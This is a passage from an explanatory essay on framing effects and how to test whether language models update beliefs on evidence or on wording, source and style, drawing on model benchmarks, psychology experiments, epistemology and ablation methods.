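| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6.3 |

The facts of each case were the same throughout, so the smaller models were largely agreeing with whichever option the question named. The larger Llama did worse than the smaller one when that option was right, probably because it agreed less readily. All nine models had to answer without reasoning first, and none was a frontier system, so the results may not hold for stronger models.

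Kim and colleagues also report a stricter score, the percentage of cases for which a model answers every version correctly. The models scored between 1.4% and 35.2% on multiple-choice questions, and all of them scored zero on yes/no questions.

That zero exaggerates the problem, for two reasons. The first is that the negative questions are ambiguous. If the case does concern courts, the benchmark counts "no" as the correct reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?" But an English speaker who says "no" may mean "no, it isn't a courts question", and the models had at most eight tokens to answer.

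Second, some of the versions are not equivalent. One asks whether the case is a courts question based on the customer's unhappiness with the closed store. The benchmark's correct answer is "no", because that unhappiness is a poor reason for classifying it that way. Without that premise, the correct answer is "yes". A model that says "yes" both times may be keeping a correct belief about the case, yet it fails the test.

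### A vote with two wordings

Wang and Zhang (2026) report a much larger effect in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They asked 82 models from 11 families to take part in an imaginary vote, 20 times under each of two wordings, and collected 3,280 responses. In the first wording, they told the model that it would survive if it chose A, but die if it chose B and fewer than half of all people chose B. In the second, they told it that everyone who chose B would die if a majority chose A, and that everyone would survive if a majority chose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first wording and 68.8% to the second.

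Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent and support this with a table of who survives in each case. The outcomes in the table match only because they filled gaps in both prompts. The first prompt omits what happens to B voters if B wins. The second omits that A voters survive if A wins, although most readers would infer it. The second also has no rule for an exact tie, while the first does.

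Filling those gaps would not oblige a voter to answer both prompts the same way. The danger of choosing B depends on what everyone else does, and a voter may assume that everyone else is reading the same prompt. If most readers choose B under the second wording, as most of the models did, then B is safe under that wording but dangerous under the first, and a voter who foresees this has good reason to answer differently. The second prompt also mentions other people's survival, which could prompt concern for them without changing any belief.

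For these reasons, the gap of 64.5 percentage points is weak evidence of drift in belief, though it does show that models from most families are easy to sway on such a choice. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models went from 25% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reasoning also seems to matter. When models reasoned before answering, the share choosing B rose from 0.3% to 25.4%, compared with 5.4% to 81.1% otherwise. However, this comparison was exploratory, and the two sets of responses may come from different models. To find out whether the two wordings produced different beliefs, a follow-up could ask each model who lives and dies in every case, and what share of people it expects to choose B.

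### Sums with a known answer

Arithmetic gives a firmer test because the correct answer depends only on the numbers, whatever the surrounding words suggest. *More or Less Wrong* tests six models on 300 comparisons between two people, such as the hours each spends cleaning. The model has to work out both totals and say whether Person B's is more than, less than or equal to Person A's. Each model gets every comparison in 14 different prompts. Some are neutral, and others include a question or remark with the word "more", "less" or "equal" at the beginning or the end.

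The measure was how often a model gave a particular answer when that answer was wrong. The table gives the results for two of the models with the extra remark at the end.

| Extra remark | GPT-4o-mini: wrongly "more" | GPT-4o-mini: wrongly "less" | Claude Sonnet 3.7: wrongly "more" | Claude Sonnet 3.7: wrongly "less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 27.1% | 45.5% | 12.2% |
| With "more" | 95.8% | 3.9% | 24.9% | 46.4% |
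| With "less" | 0.5% | 98.3% | 58.2% | 19.9% |

GPT-4o-mini almost always repeated the word in the remark. Sonnet mostly gave the opposite word, so a tendency to repeat words from the prompt cannot explain both models' answers. The researchers' example of such a remark, "Person A often spends more", may explain the difference. The model has to answer about Person B, so a model that believed the remark would answer "less", as Sonnet tended to do. If this explanation is right, GPT-4o-mini was copying a word while Sonnet was trusting a claim, and both should have answered from the sums instead.

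Letting the models reason step by step reduced most of these error rates to below 30%. When the models also had to use a fixed output format, some errors turned out to be in how they reported their answers. A model would correctly work out that Person A spends less than Person B, then answer "less" when the right label was "more". These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better at such simple arithmetic.

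### Starting beliefs and updates

A frame can change a belief without changing how the reasoner responds to evidence. Suppose a model's credence that the drug works is 0.30 under one wording of the question and 0.40 under another. After the model reads the trial report, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, its credence rises to 0.56 and 0.67 respectively. The wording affected the credence both before and after the evidence, which violates invariance, but each update is what Bayes' rule requires given the starting credence. Detecting this requires measuring the credence before and after the evidence under each wording.

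In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison with 391 people in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with statements on three topics, read three Reddit comments on each topic, and rated the statements again. Half saw a favourable statement, such as "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income", and half saw an opposing one. Scores ran from −2 to 2, and the researchers reversed those for the opposing statements so that higher scores always meant more support.

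People who saw the favourable statement initially expressed more support on two topics, deciding football matches by penalty shootouts and using weight-loss drugs. The wording did not significantly affect how far the comments then moved people on any topic. On basic income, for example, average support fell by 0.43 points among those who saw the favourable statement and by 0.36 among the others.

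The researchers then had six models simulate each participant, giving them that person's starting position and the same comments. Three updated differently depending on the wording.

| Average change in support for basic income | Favourable statement | Opposing statement |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, simulating them | −0.54 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, simulating them | −0.50 | −0.13 |

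Gemini and Llama 3.3 70B showed a similar effect on weight-loss drugs. In every significant case, support shifted less favourably among simulated people who saw the favourable statement than among those who saw the opposing one. The other three models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed no significant effect of wording on their updates.

These results don't establish that people update more soundly than models. The models were predicting how particular people would respond, so the differences may reflect mistaken assumptions about human opinion rather than the models' own beliefs. The experiment also had no standard for how much anyone should update, so people who moved equally under both wordings may have moved by the wrong amount each time. The paired statements also aren't exact opposites. Someone who thinks penalty shootouts are neither a good nor a bad way to settle a match can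 consistently disagree with both statements, but reversing one of the scores would make that view look like a framing effect.

### What an invariance test cannot show

A model that ignores all evidence passes every test of invariance, because it gives the same answer, say 0.30, to both "70 slept better" and "30 did not". A model that jumps to 0.75 after any report, good or bad, also passes. Training a model only to give the same answer to equivalent prompts would reward both behaviors.

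An experimenter can identify models that ignore evidence by varying the facts along with the wording. A report might say that 70 or 40 patients slept better, and describe each result by the number who improved or the number who did not. A good reasoner's credence should differ between the two results but stay the same between the two descriptions of each result. An experimenter who varied only the wording could not distinguish a good reasoner from a model that never changes its credence.

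Failure is uninformative in a different way, because it does not identify which answer is wrong. If a model answers 0.56 after one wording and 0.75 after the other, at least one answer is wrong, and both may be. At least one must be off by 0.095 or more, half the gap, because no single correct value can be closer than that to both. Averaging the two would make the model consistent at 0.655, which is still too high if the report deserves a likelihood ratio of 3. The arithmetic benchmark avoids this problem because its researchers knew the right answers, and a task with stated likelihoods would provide right answers for credences.

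Every such test also relies on someone's judgment that two wordings are equivalent. That judgment is sometimes easy. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between two items, then swapped the order of the items. The choice depended on the order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B, and it is hard to see what a model could legitimately learn from an order that the experimenter reversed. But the voting prompts also looked equivalent to the researchers who wrote them, and a small slip in wording would spoil even the sleeping drug comparison. "70 of 100 slept better" implies that "30 of 100 did not sleep better", but not that "30 of 100 slept worse", because some of those 30 patients may have slept as they always had.

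## The view that wording, source and genre can be evidence

Suppose "70 of 100 patients slept better" and "30 of 100 did not sleep better" are equivalent. The writer still had to pick one, and if writers pick for reasons, a reader can learn something from the choice. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this information leakage. In their view, a reader who responds differently to the two sentences may be using evidence that the invariance principle excludes.

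Two logically equivalent sentences can reasonably affect a reader differently, because she also learns which one the writer chose. Someone having written "70 slept better" is not equivalent to someone having written "30 did not", and Bayes' rule requires her to condition on everything she learned, including the choice of words. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* begins with an argument that seems to favour invariance. Anything that follows from one of two equivalent sentences also follows from the other, so both should have the same effect on a reasonable person. The premise is correct, but it covers only what follows from the sentences themselves, and not what follows from the fact that someone wrote them.

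The formal version is short. Let "A" and "B" be equivalent sentences, one of which the speaker must use, and let C be some background fact. If speakers are more likely to say "A" when C is true than when it is false, it follows that

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Sher and McKenzie therefore replace logical equivalence with information equivalence. Two sentences are information equivalent if a listener can draw no relevant conclusion from the speaker's choice between them. They must produce the same belief only if they meet this condition.

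### The half-full glass

In 2003 McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested whether speakers choose their words this way. They asked people to describe a four-ounce cup that had started either empty or full and was now filled to the two-ounce line. A blog post on public speaking, *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), gives the percentages. Their average agrees with the 59.5% that *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021) calculates from the same experiment.

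| Earlier state of the cup | Said "half full" | Said "half empty" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 88% | 12% |
| Full | 31% | 69% |

If a listener starts at even odds on whether the cup was previously full or empty and hears "half full", the likelihood ratio is 0.88/0.31, or 2.8, in favour of empty. Her credence that the cup was empty should rise from 0.50 to 0.74. If she hears "half empty", the ratio is 0.69/0.12, or 5.75, in favour of full, and her credence that it was full should rise from 0.50 to 0.85. "Half empty" is stronger evidence because English speakers generally prefer to say how full a glass is, so they tend to need a reason to say how empty it is.

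Listeners behave much as this predicts. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) report that participants were more likely to infer that a "half empty" glass had been full than that a "half full" one had been empty. Sher and McKenzie also found the effect in behavior. They gave each participant a full cup of water and an empty one, asked them to pour water from one to the other, and then asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People asked for the half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the one that had started full, and follow-up questionnaires suggested that they did not know the experiment's purpose. In a Dutch replication, 84% of those asked for the "empty" glass chose the one they had emptied, while 60% of those asked for the "full" glass chose the one they had filled.

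Glasses might be a special case, since people fill and empty them. Sher and McKenzie therefore had participants roll a die six times and describe the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% of participants reported the number of blacks if black was the rare colour on the die, but 36% did so if it was the common one. Three blacks in six rolls is equally likely with both kinds of die, so a listener who hears the number of blacks can only use the wording to guess which kind was rolled. If she guesses that the die was mostly white, she will usually be right.

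Speakers also reveal their opinions through their wording. In another experiment, participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless, with the same numbers of successful and failed projects in both cases. They were more likely to describe the brilliant team by its successes, so a positive description can carry an implicit recommendation.

### What the wording can add to the drug report

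Leaked information helps a reader only if it bears on her question. The choice of "half full" over "half empty" is evidence about a cup's past, but not about how much water it holds now. In the sleeping drug example, a writer who knows that such drugs usually help 50 patients in 100 would probably mention the 70 who slept better, while one who expected 90 might mention the 30 who did not. So the positive wording is some evidence that 70 is a good result.

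To justify the rise from 0.56 to 0.75, the positive wording would need a likelihood ratio of 7/3, as would the confident prose that swayed the gullible model. Among drugs with this trial result, writers would have to use the positive wording more than twice as often for those that work as for those that don't. If they use it for 80% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't, the ratio is 4/3 and the right credence is 0.63. The negative wording would then have a ratio of 1/2 and should lower the model's credence to 0.39.

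The phrase "with this same trial result" matters because a writer who knows nothing relevant beyond the figures in the report cannot reveal anything more about the drug, however enthusiastic the prose. The wording is useful only if it reflects something the writer knew and left out, such as the usual success rate. If the report also gave the number of patients who slept better on the placebo, readers would lose most of their reason to respond to the wording.

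There is good evidence that framing effects shrink when people already have the missing information. McKenzie and colleagues describe two experiments that Leong and others published in 2017. In one, people valued a basketball player more highly if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". A second group read one of these descriptions and estimated what a typical player manages, and those who read "made" gave lower estimates. A third group saw both percentages, with no frame, plus one of the second group's estimates. They rated the player higher when the estimate came from someone who had read "made", so the inference alone was enough to reproduce the effect. In the other experiment, the effect was much smaller among people who knew basketball well, and presumably already knew what a typical player manages, but the framing of a medical treatment swayed these people as easily as anyone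 else.

The account explains the disease problem less well. When Sher and McKenzie let people describe the two programs freely, 81% of those who preferred the certain program described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But the standard problem uses the same frame for both programs, and it isn't clear why describing both in terms of lives saved would recommend one over the other, a question Sher and McKenzie leave open.

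They also accept a burden of proof. Their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* notes that a researcher can usually check logical equivalence by inspection, whereas information equivalence depends on how people choose their words. Anyone who calls a framing effect irrational, or defends it as rational, therefore needs evidence about whether the wording was a guide to the facts. *Meaning and framing* (Fisher, 2020) takes up a further dispute about whether the comparison with a reference point is part of the words' meaning or something listeners infer from their use. If it is part of the meaning, "half full" and "half empty" are not fully equivalent.

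### Bermúdez's case for rational framing effects

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects by appealing to conflicts between values rather than to hidden information. McKenzie and colleagues summarize his argument, which he made in a 2020 book and a 2022 article. Sometimes a person holds two values and has no principle for ranking them, like Sartre's student, who was torn between leaving France to fight the Nazis and staying home to support his mother. According to Bermúdez, a rational person in this position needs to be able to frame the choice from each point of view in turn and think critically about where the two agree and differ. If that doesn't resolve the conflict, she may reasonably lean one way under one frame and the other way under the other.

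McKenzie and colleagues are sympathetic but say much remains to be shown. There is no settled theory of rational choice under unresolved conflict, and a defender would have to argue separately that each framing effect came from this kind of flexibility. Bermúdez applies the idea to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but not to simple cases like the disease problem. Most participants in framing experiments also see only one frame, which gives them little chance to compare perspectives.

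Another objection is that people themselves regard framing effects as mistakes, but it looks doubtful that everyone does so on reflection. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that respondents who saw their conflicting answers were puzzled and wished to be consistent, but they reported no data on this. McKenzie and colleagues showed people both versions of the disease problem and asked how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.4, slightly towards "reasonable", and 1.3 among people who had themselves answered differently. Arguments for and against giving the same answer to both versions made almost no difference. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question, and a popular view of rationality can be wrong.

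The more damaging objection is that two choices can each be defensible alone but foolish together. Kahneman and Tversky designed a pair of problems in which people usually chose the safe option for gains and the risky option for losses. Combined, those choices made a gamble slightly worse than the opposite pair would have, whatever the person's attitude to risk. McKenzie and colleagues concede the point, though they doubt such pairs are common outside the laboratory.

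The argument is weak when applied to belief. Conflicting values can affect whether to take the drug, but the drug either works or it doesn't, and switching perspectives adds no evidence about which is true. At most, the evidence might be too vague to support an exact probability, so that 0.53 and 0.59 would both be acceptable answers but 0.75 would not.

### Source and genre

A speaker's choice of what kind of statement to make can leak information, just as the choice between two sentences can. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) follows linguists and philosophers in treating assertion as a public commitment to the truth of a claim. Hedges, hearsay and hints commit a speaker less directly. Kinds of text also differ in how far they commit the writer. Researchers who publish a drug trial in a journal put their names to the result, and other researchers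 can hold them to it. Someone who passes on a rumour commits herself at most to having heard it. A novelist whose heroine takes the drug and sleeps for nine hours has made no claim about the drug.

The same words should therefore change a reasoner's credence by different amounts depending on where it reads them. The next example again starts from a credence of 0.30 and uses made-up frequencies for the rumour.

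| Where the claim appears | How often it would appear if the drug works / if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a small trial | 60% / 20% | 3 | 0.56 |
| Rumour | 30% / 20% | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Novel | about equally often | 1 | 0.30 |

A novel can be stronger evidence on other matters. Novelists often describe the streets of a real city accurately, and readers learn from them. These descriptions are evidence because the novelist would often have written something else if the streets had been different.

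Commitment is also only a rough guide to truth. It helps because people who may have to answer for a claim have a reason to check it first, but they lose that reason where false claims have no consequences. A difference in trust between genres is not in itself bias either. Lai found that two models called true celebrity stories fake more often than true hard news. If celebrity stories are more often false in general, some extra suspicion is sensible, even though it led to more errors in a collection where every story was true.

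### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

Du and colleagues built a benchmark, EoBench, to measure how language models respond to such differences. They took 3,462 facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and replaced each correct answer with a wrong one. They stated each false claim in 19 ways, for a total of 65,778 statements. After each statement, they asked the model two questions, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?" They counted the model as accepting the claim only if it answered no to the first and yes to the second. They used only facts that the model answered correctly without the false statement.

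They tested 18 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and dropped two that knew too few of the facts. For each of the other 16, they ranked the 19 types of statement by how often the model accepted the claim. Ten types had an average rank that differed from chance. The last column here is a judgment about which of those differences a careful reader could defend.

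| Type of statement | Persuasiveness | Defensible? |
|---|---|---|
| Cites an authority, such as the World Factbook | High | Yes, where such citations are usually genuine |
| Hedges ("might be") | Low | Yes, because the speaker is unsure |
| Reports a belief ("my brother believes") | Low | Yes, because the speaker doesn't vouch for it |
| Counterfactual ("if Berlin weren't…, London would be…") | Low | Yes, because it implies that the claim is false |
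| Asks a leading question ("Isn't London…?") | Low | Yes, because a question invites correction |
| Asks the model to suppose the claim | High | Yes, as playing along, but not as belief |
| Uses formal language | High | Barely, since formality is easy to put on |
| Tells the model to remember the claim | High | Only as obedience |
| Appeals to emotion | High | No |
| Talks as if to a child | High | No |

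The oddest result is that child-directed speech sways the models. Adults mostly teach children true things, but calling the listener "sweetie" is not evidence that the speaker knows geography. The models may also have been responding to the apparent confirmation of an answer, since one example asks where the French king lives and then congratulates the listener on answering London.

Sarcasm ("Oh sure, everyone knows…") and hearsay did not rank reliably below average in persuasiveness, though both should have. Sarcasm should have been among the least persuasive types, because a sarcastic speaker means the opposite of what they say. Nor did "definitely" rank reliably above average.

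Even the defensible differences concern only which statements should count for more, and don't show that the models moved by the right amount. Suppose a model starts with a generous one-in-a-thousand credence that London is the capital of France, and the citation of the World Factbook has a likelihood ratio of 100. Its credence should rise to about 9%, so it should still answer "Paris". Any model that accepted the claim either overreacted or was going along with the user for the sake of conversation, and the answers to the two yes-or-no questions don't show which.

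Larger Llama and Gemma models accepted fewer of the false claims, while instruction-tuned Qwen models accepted them fairly readily at every size. Instruction tuning generally made models harder to persuade, but it made Qwen3-8B easier to persuade. In some families, the differences between types of statement also grew with size, so the larger models seem to have been more selective as well as harder to persuade. None of the 16 models was close to the strongest models of late 2026, and the statements came from templates, which made them stiffer than what users would probably write.

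### Clues that carry no information

To test whether someone responds to a cue because it is evidence, an experimenter can tell her that it isn't. Experimenters normally assign wordings at random, so the frame is uninformative, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. But the participants don't have this information, and neither does a language model that receives a single prompt. The prompt could state that a coin toss decided between "70 slept better" and "30 did not". A model that had been treating the choice of words as evidence should then ignore it, and any remaining effect would be drift.

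Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, ran a comparable test on people, using irrelevant clues in a story. Participants read about a series of thefts with two suspects, then received ten clues and estimated the probability of each suspect's guilt after each one. They knew in advance that a clue had a 45% chance of pointing to the real thief, a 30% chance of pointing to the other suspect, and a 25% chance of pointing to neither. The neutral clues mentioned neither man, and the opening story included a similarly uninformative detail about a local artist whose sketches of the two suspects looked much alike. Participants earned more for accurate answers.

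Each clue against a suspect has a likelihood ratio of 0.45/0.30, or 1.5. If one man has three more clues against him than the other, the odds of his guilt are 1.5³ to 1, which is a probability of 0.77. A neutral clue has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave the probability at 0.77. Participants often moved back towards 0.5, as if the new clue had cancelled part of the case against him. Albertazzi and colleagues estimate that people treated neutral clues as informative about 12% of the time.

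A second group got the same story, but with each neutral clue replaced by a message that there was no new clue. The effect disappeared, so the story alone did not cause it. A third group solved the same problem with coloured balls drawn from an urn, where white balls served as the neutral clues, and showed a weaker effect.

The participants' habit would make some sense in ordinary conversation. People usually mention things because they matter, and a detective who produces a pair of useless sketches might well have nothing better. But these participants knew exactly how often neutral clues appeared and that the clues favoured neither suspect, so that reasoning doesn't justify their habit. The change is also predictable from the starting point, down from 0.77 and up from 0.23, which violates the martingale property. In a simulation by Albertazzi and colleagues, decision-makers who updated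 like the participants needed more evidence before they were confident enough to act.

### Labels in a prompt and labels in training

A label such as "fiction" or "this claim is false" should be the easiest cue to use, because it directly indicates how reliable the text is. Whether a language model takes the label into account may depend on whether the text appears in a prompt or in its training data.

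In a prompt, the label is still in the model's context when it answers, but the model may not use it properly, since models have trouble with much simpler negations. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37 to 71% of cases, for example by naming Madrid when asked what is not the capital of Spain. They attribute this to models handling "not" by suppressing the original answer rather than using it to work out what to exclude. If the suppression is too weak, the model still gives the original answer.

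Training, by contrast, adjusts a model's internal weights so that it predicts its training documents better, and the model can no longer see those documents when it answers a question. One failure of training is negation neglect, in which a model trained on documents labelled false or fictional comes to accept the claims in them. One plausible explanation is that the model is trained to produce the claim itself, while the label is only nearby text that may not affect the model's answer when a later question omits it.

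Models can learn invented facts this way when nothing marks the facts as invented. In *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o made up events, including the people and places involved, and wrote them up as news articles, encyclopedia entries, blog posts, corporate documents and social media feeds. The researchers then trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. The models became better at answering questions about the events. They improved least when trained on structured lists of the invented facts, and more when trained on the varied documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues caution that the models may partly have learned the general character of the invented material rather than the individual facts. They did not test whether a warning label would change the results.

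Negation neglect is therefore not an example of a reader weighing a cue badly. A model that learned a false claim in training from a document that labelled it false might still discount the same document correctly in a prompt. The only way to find out is to test the model with the label in the prompt.

### Cues that anyone can copy

A reader should give weight to a cue only if it correlates with truth in the setting where the reader encounters it. Style-swap experiments, which rewrite a text in a different style while keeping its claims, can show that a model responds to a cue, but not whether it should. Judging that requires separate data on how often texts with the cue are true.

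A cue that was once good evidence can stop being so. Suppose that 40% of true medical claims online cite a named institution, and 10% of false ones do. The citation then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and raises a reader's probability that a claim is true from 0.30 to 0.63. If the people who spread false claims notice this and begin to cite institutions just as often, the ratio falls to 1. A reader who hasn't noticed the change will still go to 0.63, although only 30% of the claims with citations are now true. A language model is particularly exposed to this error, because it learned from old text how much weight to give each cue, and people who want to mislead it may use those cues in prompts.

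EoBench shows how easy it is to make a false claim look well sourced. Du and colleagues needed only ten templates to attach respected names, such as the United Nations or the British Library, to 3,462 false claims, and the models accepted claims in this form more readily than average. But a reader can check a citation by looking up what the named source really says, which isn't possible with a formal or confident tone.

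## The view that evidence must cause the change, and how ablation tests it

A model can arrive at the probability the evidence supports without the evidence having caused the change. Suppose a model starts at a probability of 0.30, reads an enthusiastic report of the drug trial and answers 0.56, as Bayes' rule requires for a likelihood ratio of 3. But it responded only to the enthusiasm, and would also have answered 0.56 after an equally enthusiastic report of a trial in which the drug failed. On the causal view, the change is unwarranted even though its size is correct, because the trial result did not cause it.

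A Bayesian would also fault this model, because its habit violates Bayes' rule when a trial fails. Bayesians and causal theorists rarely disagree about a model's overall habits, but they differ over individual changes, which Bayesians judge by size and causal theorists by cause. Experimenters look for the cause by ablation, which means removing or replacing one component of an input while holding the rest fixed, to measure that component's effect.

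### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it the basing relation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, 2002). McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, distinguishes having good reasons for a belief from believing it on the basis of those reasons. The model that responded only to enthusiasm has a good reason to answer 0.56, because the trial result is in its prompt, but it does not base its answer on that result.

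A belief can also be based on a bad reason. In *Epistemic Reasons II*, Bobby expects to see an old friend again because of a message in a fortune cookie, while Jessie has groundless beliefs because of a brain lesion. The message is Bobby's reason for his belief, whereas the lesion explains Jessie's beliefs but is not her reason for them. A causal test therefore cannot replace a judgment about how strongly the evidence supports the claim, and both are needed.

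The natural account of basing is that the reason must help cause the belief, but two kinds of case are problems for it. In one, the reason causes the belief by the wrong route, and Bondy (2017) notes in *Epistemic basing relation* that the belief is then not based on the reason. For example, a model might raise its credence because the sentence about a trial contains the word "success", and so would respond the same way to "no success". If an experimenter deletes the sentence, the credence falls, and the model seems to have used the trial's result. Replacing the result with its opposite shows that it didn't, because the credence stays high.

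Ablation can also miss a cause when a second one is enough to produce the same answer. Suppose the report gives the trial result and adds that a doctor recommends the drug because of it, and the model answers 0.56 after reading either or both. Deleting only the result or only the recommendation doesn't change the answer, so the experimenter also has to delete both together.

Bondy also describes a dispositional account, in which a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose the reason. Removing the reason to see whether the belief changes is close to what an ablation does. Researchers can rarely make a person lose a reason, so they compare groups of people instead. With a language model, they can start a new conversation, leave out the trial result and ask again.

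### Influences that have nothing to do with the truth

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while Harvard students who knew the same arguments tended to reject it. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks when such a discovery should make someone less confident in a belief. She defines an irrelevant influence as one that has affected a person's belief but does not bear on its truth. Being born in San Francisco may influence a woman's views on gay rights without bearing on whether they are true, but it does bear on whether a friend is right about where she was born.

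Ablation can show that enthusiastic prose influenced a model's credence, but not that the prose was irrelevant in this sense. Vavova also allows that many irrelevant influences are harmless. A clear layout might be one of these if it only helps the model find the trial result.

Ronald Dworkin suggested that someone with good evidence for a belief needn't worry about an irrelevant influence on it, such as her upbringing. She can count it as luck that the influence inclined her towards what the evidence supports. Vavova describes a case where this reasoning fails. A volunteer reads some data on pet therapy and finds them convincing. The experimenters then tell her that they subliminally primed half of the volunteers to read the data that way, but won't say which half. She can't reassure herself by noting how convincing the data are, because they would also have convinced her if she had been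 primed.

Vavova concludes that people must revise their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. She gives no general rule for how much to revise, because correcting for an influence requires knowing what it did. The volunteer doesn't know what the influence did, but an experimenter who has run the right ablations on a model does, at least roughly.

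White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with an example in which the cause of a belief also justifies it. He believes that his friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. In Vavova's summary, White argues that evidence of irrelevant influence undermines a belief only because it points to disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled because equally able people at Harvard came to the opposite view. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but their beliefs would still be suspect.

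The same dispute arises for language models. Two runs of a model on different wordings are a little like Cohen and his Harvard counterpart, and an invariance test measures how much their answers differ. If Vavova is right, a model can have a problem that no such test reveals. It might give the same answer under every wording because it always responds to the drug's reassuring brand name, and an experimenter would discover this only by changing the name.

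### Four versions of one report

An experimenter can test the causal standard with two counterfactuals. If the evidence caused the change, the change should disappear when she removes the trial result but keeps the persuasive style, and remain in full when she removes the style but keeps the result. Most real changes will meet each condition only partly, so she needs to test all four combinations, with the result and the style each present or absent. The table gives invented answers for the drug example, with log-odds in brackets.

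| | No trial result | Trial result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 0.30 (−0.85) | 0.56 (+0.25) |
| Persuasive style | 0.40 (−0.41) | 0.75 (+1.10) |

The trial result, stated in plain prose, raises the model's log-odds by 1.10, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3. Persuasive style without the result raises them by 0.44. If the two effects were additive, the full report would raise the log-odds by 1.54, to a credence of 0.67. The full report actually raised them by 1.95. The remaining 0.41 is the interaction, the part of the change that appears only when style and evidence occur together.

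The model moved by 0.85 more than the trial result could justify. Comparing the four answers shows that the style produces 0.44 of this excess even with no result to report, and the other 0.41 only when there is a result.

The share of the whole change attributed to the evidence depends on which component the experimenter adds first.

| Way of dividing the change of 1.95 | Evidence | Style |
|---|---|---|
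| Add the evidence, then the style | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Add the style, then the evidence | 1.50 | 0.44 |
| Shapley split | 1.30 | 0.64 |

(Because of rounding, two of the rows come to slightly less than 1.95.) The Shapley split comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among partners. It averages each component's contribution over every order in which the components can be added. With two components, each gets half of the interaction. By this method, the evidence accounts for 67% of the change, compared with 56% or 77% when only one order is used.

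Choosing one of these divisions reveals nothing about the model, because different explanations fit the same four answers. The persuasive prose may have made the model trust the trial more, raising the trial's likelihood ratio from 3 to 4.5. Or the trial result may have made the enthusiasm more credible, so that it multiplied the odds by 7/3 instead of 14/9. Either way, the starting odds are multiplied by 7. The interaction depends on both components together, so there is no fact about how much of it is due to each.

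The Shapley split can also mislead when used to judge drift. It attributes 1.30 to the evidence, more than the trial result justifies, and so understates how much of the excess comes from the style. It is better to compare the styles directly, with the trial result present both times. Changing the style then moves the model from 0.56 to 0.75, or 0.85 in log-odds.

Good reasoning requires some interactions. Suppose one source is right seven times in eight about yes-or-no questions, and another is right half the time. Before either source reports, their records provide no evidence about the drug. Once they report, the better source's report has a likelihood ratio of 7 and the other's has a ratio of 1. A good record should therefore affect belief only through its interaction with the report, and a model that showed no such interaction would be making a mistake.

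Interactions also depend on the scale used to measure credence. The trial result raises a credence of 0.30 by 26 percentage points but a credence of 0.90 by only 6. An experimenter using percentage points would therefore find an interaction between the evidence and anything that alters the starting credence, even in a perfect Bayesian. Using log-odds avoids this problem, but the estimates are still noisy. Because an interaction combines four averages, estimating it as precisely as a simple difference takes about twice as many runs per version.

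### Rewriting the style without touching the evidence

The arithmetic is valid only if the experimenter has changed just what she meant to change, which is hard with real prose. In making the report plainer, she might replace "70 of 100 patients" with "most patients" and so lose evidence. In making it livelier, she might replace "slept better" with "slept dramatically better", which is a new claim about the drug. Evidence can also remain in the version that is supposed to have none. If she deletes the result but leaves "these exciting findings", a reader can guess how the trial went, and some of the rise from 0.30 to 0.40 may come from that guess.

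A fairly simple check is to list the factual claims in each version and compare the lists. She can also ask people who have seen only one version how many patients took part and what the drug was tested against. For the version without a result, she can ask them to guess whether the trial succeeded. If they guess better than chance, that version still contains evidence about the result. Often the safest design is to keep the result in one fixed sentence and vary only the prose around it.

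Rewriting also leaves traces that have nothing to do with facts, and these can look like effects of style. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial remedy, developed for reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. It estimates how much an attribute of a text, such as its length or sentiment, affects the score. Simply comparing texts with and without the attribute confuses its effect with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. Having a language model rewrite each text to change the attribute is better, but the rewriter changes other things too. *RATE* therefore rewrites each text twice, changing the attribute and then changing it back, and compares the two rewrites, since both have been through the rewriter.

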